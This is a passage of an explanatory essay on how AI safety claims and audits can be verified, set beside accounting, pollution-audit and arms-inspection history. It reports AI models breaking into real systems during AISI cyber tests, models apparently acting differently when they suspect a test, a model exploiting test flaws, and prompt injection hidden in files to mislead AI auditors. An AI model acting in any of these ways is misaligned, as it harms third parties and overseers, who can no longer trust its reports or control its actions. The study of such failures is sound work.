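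A valid proof that AISI had run the exercise as planned and scored it correctly would have revealed none of this. Once AISI knew what the agents had done, it wanted to know whether they had understood that their targets were real. In August it could not tell. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI calling the evidence "a mixed picture".

For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI replayed the scenario with changes. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance does not fully explain its behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave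 differently in real use.

Anthropic also examined the events, in which its model had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither organisation was a neutral investigator, because Anthropic had made the model and AISI had deliberately given it internet access with some safeguards switched off.

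Preparing for an outside inquiry can also expose a gap before the outsiders have read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). As with the eleventh training run, a valid proof about the first search would not have revealed the missing set.

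### What METR saw and what its readers could see

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026 and did not always agree with them. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen follow-up questions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In another review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

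In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version of the August report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

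Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. A verdict of "low risk" alone would have left out this reason, which matters because the next model may be more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

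The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Only someone with access to the withheld examples could correct the overly favourable impression the public report gave, and public readers have to take that correction on trust.

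The reviewers were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement is worth. Suppose that such a review returns "low risk" for 95 percent of safe models and for 70 percent of dangerous ones. A reader who began with even odds that a model was safe should then move only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58 percent.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The designers of a zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, can calculate the chance that a false claim passes, given their stated assumptions.

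METR has since gained much deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that it kept no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company also supplied computers and office space.

Even with deeper access, deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold set in advance still required judgment. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

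Readers also saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence could be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. METR's conclusions were better informed than in October but harder for others to check.

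### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough an audit was. Brundage leads AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular AI systems with limited time and access, much as outside evaluators do today. At higher levels, they see more confidential information and depend less on what the company tells them. The highest level calls for continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors, which is what a treaty between rivals would need.

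By this standard, METR's October review would probably rank near the bottom, because it relied on a single document written by Anthropic. The six staff with access to internal tools can more easily notice if a document leaves something out.

The scale grades the quality of an audit, not the safety of the model. Two teams could audit the same model equally thoroughly and still disagree about whether it is safe. Some of the paper's authors come from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models, so they are describing a profession they hope to see grow.

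### Why a rival might prefer a fixed rule

A government that distrusts an auditor can't rerun the auditor's judgment the way it can recheck a proof. It also has to worry that someone has influenced the auditor, who may depend on the company for money or continued access. If two governments agree to require "adequate safeguards", each can declare the other's inadequate whenever it suits, but if they agree on a limit of 10²⁶ operations, even an inspector who dislikes one of them has to apply the same number to both.

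Open-ended inspections also put secrets at greater risk. In the example of the failed cooling system, the auditor wanted electricity records and interviews with staff. A spy would ask for much the same things as an honest inspector, and the company would find it hard to refuse without looking guilty. With a fixed predicate, the prover knows in advance exactly what it will have to reveal.

Cotra proposes to address unreliable judgment by publishing the evidence behind it. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could decide for themselves what the evidence means. Bad or overly friendly evaluators would also be easier to spot. Cotra accepts that companies will insist on some redactions, and METR's November assessment shows how much these can remove. If the parties are rival states, each will probably most want to hide the most informative evidence.

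Cotra also doubts that verification is the right aim for now. In this view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Outside investigators should therefore act more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for ways to test them. This suggests that the parties don't yet know what to write in a fixed predicate, which counts against using one. It also counts against relying heavily on auditors' verdicts, since auditors have no settled methods either.

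### Taking one claim apart

Some judgments that seem to require an expert, such as "this model was evaluated properly," include narrower claims that a machine could check. The table separates what technical evidence could settle from what it would leave open. It doesn't account for the computation that proofs require, which today rules out full proofs of long safety tests.

| Part of the claim | What technical evidence could settle | What it would leave open |
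|---|---|---|
| The company released the model it had tested | Both models match the same commitment | Whether staff use a different model internally |
| The score is correct | The committed model's answers produce this score under an exact marking rule | Whether the marking rule is sensible |
| The company reported every test | Every test in a committed log appears in the report | Whether it ran tests outside the log |
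| The model had not seen the questions | No exact copy is in the committed training data | Whether the data is complete or contains close paraphrases |
| The testers tried hard enough | How many attempts they made and how much computing power they used | Whether a cleverer tester would have succeeded |
| The model did not behave specially for the test | Very little | Whether it recognised the test and changed its behaviour |
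| The questions covered the important dangers | The questions match an agreed list | Whether the list is any good |

The easiest ways for a developer to mislead its auditors are to substitute a different model or report a false score, and technical evidence deals with both well. The auditor can then spend more time on harder questions. The hardest may be whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* concedes could happen more often than the company believes.

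Judgment can also lead to new predicates. Before July 2026, AISI routinely gave agents internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says AISI has since stopped. A network tap could check every second that no test machine can reach the open internet, but somebody first had to notice the strange data transfers and decide that they mattered. An agreement that relied on fixed predicates would therefore need a way to add new ones, and the parties would have to negotiate each addition.

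### AI models as inspectors

Some researchers hope to combine an auditor's flexibility with a machine's ability to keep secrets by having an AI model read the confidential material and release only a short verdict. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose that such a model could replace a trusted intermediary. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, the material it may read and the answers it may give. The model runs in an isolated environment and retains nothing afterwards.

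In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data. A model reads the company's code and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the company stores data in a way that would endanger customers if someone broke in. The question is too vague to express as a circuit, so the model has to make the judgment a human auditor would otherwise make.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because nobody can prove that the model will understand the question correctly. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether the points of a network were coloured with three colours so that no two connected points matched. An ordinary program does this perfectly, but the model was right only 35 percent of the time and recognised just 14 percent of the valid colourings. It did better at writing code for the check than at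 doing the check itself. Current models are far better, but ordinary programs are still better suited to exact checks like this one.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype in which an AI auditor inspects private files. It works roughly as follows.

1. The prover hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes, so that it cannot alter a file during the audit.
2. The verifier's own AI agent breaks a broad question into many small ones.
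3. The auditor searches and reads the files, then answers each small question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
4. The prover and the auditor sign a running hash of everything they exchange.

The verifier never sees the files or the auditor's reasons. A limit on the number of questions stops it from extracting a long secret one bit at a time. Four possible answers carry at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal no more than

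40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits,

which is far too little to copy a model's weights. It is enough to learn valuable ideas, though. A rival could spend one question on whether a developer uses a particular training method. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question first, but it could then refuse the awkward ones.

Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The system found that the code implemented what the paper described in 18 cases, partly did so in two and did not in one. When Rowstron gave the verifier the wrong paper, the system correctly answered "no" for all 21. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. Rowstron's own draft paper described a limit on questions, and the system had also found that an early version of the code lacked it, so an AI auditor can sometimes find what is missing.

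The system was much less consistent on questions that call for an opinion, such as whether the code was of production quality. Three of the five questions concerned only the code, so giving the verifier the wrong paper should not have changed the answers, but 18 of those 63 answers changed. That is 29 percent, though Rowstron puts the share at less than 20 percent. In one case the auditor called a codebase complete, but another AI tool with full access found its source files empty. That tool disagreed with 11 of the system's answers in all. Both used Google's Gemini models, so they may share errors that the comparison could not reveal.

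A dishonest prover can attack the auditor through the files it reads, for instance by hiding an instruction to ignore all errors. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot reliably prevent this. The prover would leave a signed record of the trick, which could deter a company that fears a lawsuit but might matter less to a state.

The prototype only simulated its protected hardware, and it sent parts of the files to an outside company's model because smaller models performed worse. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a related system that runs the model itself inside a protected environment. Duddu and He found that the model could still leak secrets in its answers, so they trained it to resist such leaks and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. These changes lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points.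 The system still relies on the chip maker, as attestation does, and does not defend against attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

Choosing the model is also difficult. To check an attestation fully, the parties need to know exactly which model is running, which favours models with public weights. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with the weights can search in private for inputs that fool the model. A state could rehearse an inspection thousands of times and submit only the files that passed. A secret model would make rehearsal harder, but the prover would have to trust whoever supplied the model.

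Anthropic's *Risk Report* already includes a less demanding kind of AI review, in which Claude assesses the company's argument about Claude models. Rivals would want an inspector more independent of the prover and a way to challenge the inspector's mistakes. In Rowstron's system, the auditor writes a full account of its reasoning but encrypts it so that only the prover can read it. A court could order a company to hand over that account, but a rival government would have to ask the prover for it.

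## Do auditors paid by the company they audit tell the truth?

Auditors can gradually come to favour the companies they check without taking a bribe. Researchers call this capture, and it starts with the fact that in most audits the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. The auditor often wants to sell the company other services too. Staff also move between auditors and the companies they audit, so a junior auditor may be checking the books of a future employer.

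*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most professionals who slant their conclusions do so without realising it. The paper calls this process moral seduction, because the pressure builds up gradually. Suppose an auditor lets a company count a sale of 1 million euros in December, although the goods leave the warehouse in January. A year later, the company wants to do the same with 3 million euros. If the auditor refuses, the auditor has to explain why it agreed the first time. After a few more years, an honest report would embarrass the auditor as much as the company.

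Auditors who mean to be honest may still be biased towards the companies that pay them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgments shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. According to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, the American accountants' professional body accepts that auditors face such pressures but maintains that they can be independent enough for others to rely on them.

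### Enron and the law that followed

By 2000, consulting had overtaken auditing as the main source of profit for the five largest accounting firms. According to *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, consulting brought in up to 70 percent of revenue in some cases. In June of that year, the SEC proposed banning auditors from selling many of these services to companies they audited. According to Moore and colleagues, the firms lobbied against the plan and gave much more money to the political parties. Members of Congress then pressed the SEC to weaken it. The final rule let auditors keep consulting but required companies to disclose what they paid.

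The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. In late 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for earlier years by about $650 million, and soon went bankrupt. Andersen had already approved Waste Management's accounts, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Another Andersen client, WorldCom, later revised its profits down by $9 billion.

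The audit fee alone, $25 million a year, gave Andersen an incentive to keep Enron happy, so the consulting fees don't prove that consulting corrupted the audit. A ban on consulting would have left that incentive in place.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish failures. The act made chief executives answerable for their companies' accounts and required independent directors on the committees that oversee audits. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, though not tax advice.

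Moore and colleagues think the Sarbanes-Oxley Act improved the appearance of auditors' independence more than their actual independence, above all because the company still pays its auditor. The act requires a new lead partner every five years, but the same firm can keep the client indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change firms.

### What the inspectors find

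The PCAOB examines a selection of each large firm's audits every year and reports how many had a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The table shows the combined rate for the Big Four firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC. The figures up to 2022 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the later ones from Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

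| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In 2025 the rates ranged from 5 percent at Deloitte and EY to 13 percent at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did much worse, at 34 and 33 percent. Inspectors also found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

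An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are right, because an auditor can skip a check and still approve correct figures. The rates also cover only some of a firm's audits. PwC's rate is based on 64 audits, six of them deficient, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, describes the fall in rates as meaningful progress but warns against treating the reports as a full assessment of a firm.

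The rates depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better auditing alone explains the latest fall. Kramer calculates that such a fall would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times, so something must have changed, possibly the regulator. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and that the penalties fell by half.

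EY's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC official who can rule on firms' challenges both used to work at EY. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about EY, but has no evidence that they intervened and calls the whole argument speculative. The law keeps the inspection process confidential, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The PCAOB was added to watch auditors, but the public can't check its independence either.

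Credit ratings are another example. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans into complicated securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Many securities with top grades later lost most of their value. One study found that an agency's internal monitoring team had judged such securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. Another compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that payment matters, but companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways too. To isolate the effect of the payment system, someone would have to change it for randomly chosen companies and leave it alone for the rest.

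### An experiment with 473 factories

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit that included measurements on three visits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing the work. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

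The study covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
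3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random fifth of the measurements and repeated them, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

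Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary), with most of the drop in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts and many were still over the limit. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties,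 such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

The pollution estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They also can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once. Environmental audits in Gujarat may also differ from audits elsewhere.

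Even so, the Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence than a scandal, because it assigned factories to the new system at random. It also counts against relying on milder reforms. Gujarat already made factories change auditors every three years, which goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley, and its audits were still unreliable.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors?

AI companies mostly choose their own outside evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, the company and the evaluator usually negotiate a separate confidential contract for each assessment, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. A company can therefore look for an evaluator it expects to be lenient.

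AI auditors differ in how they are funded. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks its clients for the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept a significant amount of free model use.

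The company decides what the evaluator can see, and often what it can publish, no matter who pays. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing their research, and treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several detailed ones. But an evaluator that found a serious danger before release would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public. Anthropic now claims no veto over METR's risk analysis, though it still redacts evidence.

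Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases and sets broad expectations for their access. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results.

Some rules from finance would be hard to apply to AI auditing. Outside AI, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its income. There are few leading AI companies, and an evaluator with five clients that paid equally would get 20 percent of its income from each. Many of the experts who could do the work also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other experts contribute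 if they disclosed theirs. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment systems that don't make auditors depend on the companies they check.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund resembles the pool in Gujarat, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that a pool would work alone, because companies that could still choose their auditors would shop for lenient ones. Someone other than the companies would have to assign the evaluators, and someone would have to check their work.

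Checking AI audits would be harder than checking the audits in Gujarat. Two competent teams that sampled the same chimney should get similar readings, but competent AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking skills in which performance rose by up to 59 percent when the UK AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. In another case, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

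A repeat test is useful only if both teams use the same setup and scoring rules. Each choice an evaluator has to make also leaves more room for the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe.

OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. This should help them find dangerous abilities that a poorly run test would miss, but they depend on OpenAI to share everything it knows.

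### Which kinds of capture would a proof prevent?

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model helps with 9 percent of dangerous requests but reports 2 percent to please the company. A cryptographic proof of the score would prevent this. Because an AI test is itself a computation, the proof can cover the measurement as well as the arithmetic. In a factory audit, a proof could show that someone had averaged the chimney readings correctly, but not that anyone had taken them.

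The evaluator could still please the company by choosing a weak test. It might stop at 10 million tokens when 100 million would have revealed a dangerous skill, and the proof of the low score would be valid. It could also narrow the scope, for example by testing only the public chatbot when the company's researchers use a version with fewer safeguards.

A proof cannot help if the evaluator withholds an embarrassing result, since nobody has to publish the proof. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If auditors published that plan, readers would notice a missing answer, but not a question the auditor had left out of the plan to avoid trouble.

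If companies could prove their own scores, they would need no evaluator to report them, but someone would still have to write the predicate that determines which scores count. Companies would have good reason to lobby that person, much as accounting firms lobbied the SEC in 2000. Unlike one bad report from a captured auditor, a weak predicate would let every company pass until the parties agreed to change it.

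### Are AI evaluators different?

Some AI evaluators are better protected from client pressure than Andersen was. METR doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which an evaluator afraid of losing a client might not have done.

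But METR still depends on the companies for access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may fear losing it if their findings are unwelcome. Donations can also create bias. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and many donors presumably share that concern. A company could reasonably worry that such an evaluator would tend to overstate the risks.

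Evaluators also depend on their reputation, because nobody has to listen to them. Arthur Andersen depended on its reputation too, and the Enron scandal destroyed the firm. The kind of reputation worth having depends on who rewards it. In Gujarat, factories chose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. An evaluator that answers to donors or governments has more reason to be known for rigour than one that needs AI companies to hire it again.

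A government could test whether auditors paid by the company tell the truth, rather than guess at their motives. A second team would repeat a random fifth of each evaluator's tests, with the same setup, and see whether the differences tended to favour the company.

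## Can international inspectors stay neutral and keep secrets?

International inspectors depend on governments to lend them staff, pay their budgets and vote on their leaders, though they don't depend on fees from those they check. Inspectors, or agents posing as inspectors, may pass one state's secrets to another. A government may also distort or reject findings it dislikes, or punish the people who made them. Either problem can occur without the other, since an inspector may spy but still report truthfully, or may keep every secret and still lose the job over an honest report.

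### Thirty-nine tons of growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had to declare what it had, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the declarations.

Iraq said its biological work had consisted of ten people doing defensive research. But in 1988 it had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so this was enough for about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally buy packs of 1 kg or less because it spoils once opened. UNSCOM could find only 22 tons. Iraq said rioters had destroyed the rest in provincial hospitals, and it produced delivery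 papers that it later admitted having "recreated" (United Nations, 1995).

UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and confronted the government in February 1995, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

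The inspectors got the first confession by following a clue about growth medium, which a fixed predicate probably would not have covered because growth medium is legal and hospitals need it. They got the second only with the help of a defector. UNSCOM later acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that its own favourable conclusions had generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value (United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999)).

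### Antennas in the camera relays

Governments lent UNSCOM almost all its staff and much of its equipment. It watched Iraqi factories and laboratories with video cameras, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reports that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which had little to do with banned weapons. The US government told neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swede who then led UNSCOM, nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler, though the CIA told their American deputy. US officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and decided it was worth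 taking, partly because they thought discovery was unlikely.

UNSCOM also eavesdropped on Iraqi security units itself to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, using scanners that one of its inspectors had obtained from Israeli intelligence, Time reported. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this. But the units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States kept the intercepts that UNSCOM didn't need. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that these intercepts helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

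The Washington Post and The Boston Globe revealed the scanner operation on 6 January 1999, and the US government confirmed that it had helped UNSCOM intercept Iraqi radio traffic. Gellman's account of the hidden antennas followed on 2 March. This account is less well supported, because it relies on unnamed officials and secret documents, and the government would neither confirm nor deny it. Ekeus doubted the story, saying that Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed the antennas.

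Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, before these revelations. But it had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and after the revelations UNSCOM could no longer convincingly deny it. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

### A successor with its own staff

Article 100 of the UN Charter barred UNMOVIC's staff, like all UN employees, from taking instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) allowed unpaid experts from governments only in special circumstances. The table draws on that plan and on UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*.

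| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Lent and paid by governments | UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then 0.8% of Iraq's oil sales | A small share of Iraq's oil sales |
| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly its own |
| Training | Mostly on the job | Several weeks before deployment |

Owning the equipment may have been the most useful change, since the American agents had got into UNSCOM by supplying a system it couldn't build itself. But governments could still place agents in UNMOVIC. It borrowed a few specialists from them, including communications staff, and communications work had been the agents' cover in 1996. A UN contract also doesn't stop anyone from secretly working for a government.

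Independence also made it harder to recruit experts. In UNSCOM's early years, many governments lent it their best experts. UNMOVIC had to recruit openly, and the few people who had made biological weapons came from very few countries. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003, so its design had only a short test.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of both bias and leaking secrets. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board of 35 governments declared Iran in breach of its obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials said that a biased report by the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had given the attackers a pretext, and that the agency had passed information to Israel. Grossi replied that the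 report contained little new information and had not caused the war, and that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. The law took effect on 2 July, and the inspectors left two days later. Some returned in August. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over in November, after the agency's board censured Iran again.

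Iran has not let international inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). In the most recent quarter, the inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't say what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade, which it should normally check every month. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

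The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump threatens more strikes on its nuclear sites. Its envoy argues that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Grossi calls access Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). The agency says it could return at short notice and has suggested a gradual return.

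Nobody has publicly established that an inspector helped choose a target. But even honest inspectors can't control what member governments do with their reports. In November, the Associated Press saw the International Atomic Energy Agency's confidential report on Iran on the day member states received it.

An inventory of AI chips would carry a similar risk. A state that feared an attack would have a reason to shut inspectors out, and its rivals would then lose information about its data centres when they were most worried about them.

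### Three kinds of pressure on one organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the worldwide ban on these weapons. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove its director, José Bustani of Brazil, whom it accused of mismanagement and bias. Bustani had been trying to send chemical inspectors to Baghdad, which might have weakened the American case for war. The Sun Journal reported that a former deputy to the US official John Bolton said this was a particular reason Bolton wanted Bustani gone.

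OPCW member states dismissed Director-General Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002). Abstentions didn't count, so about a third of the members were enough to remove him. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and an OPCW official told Arms Control Today that it had hinted it might withhold the money. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful in *Judgment No. 2232* and awarded Bustani compensation, but by then the OPCW had a new director.

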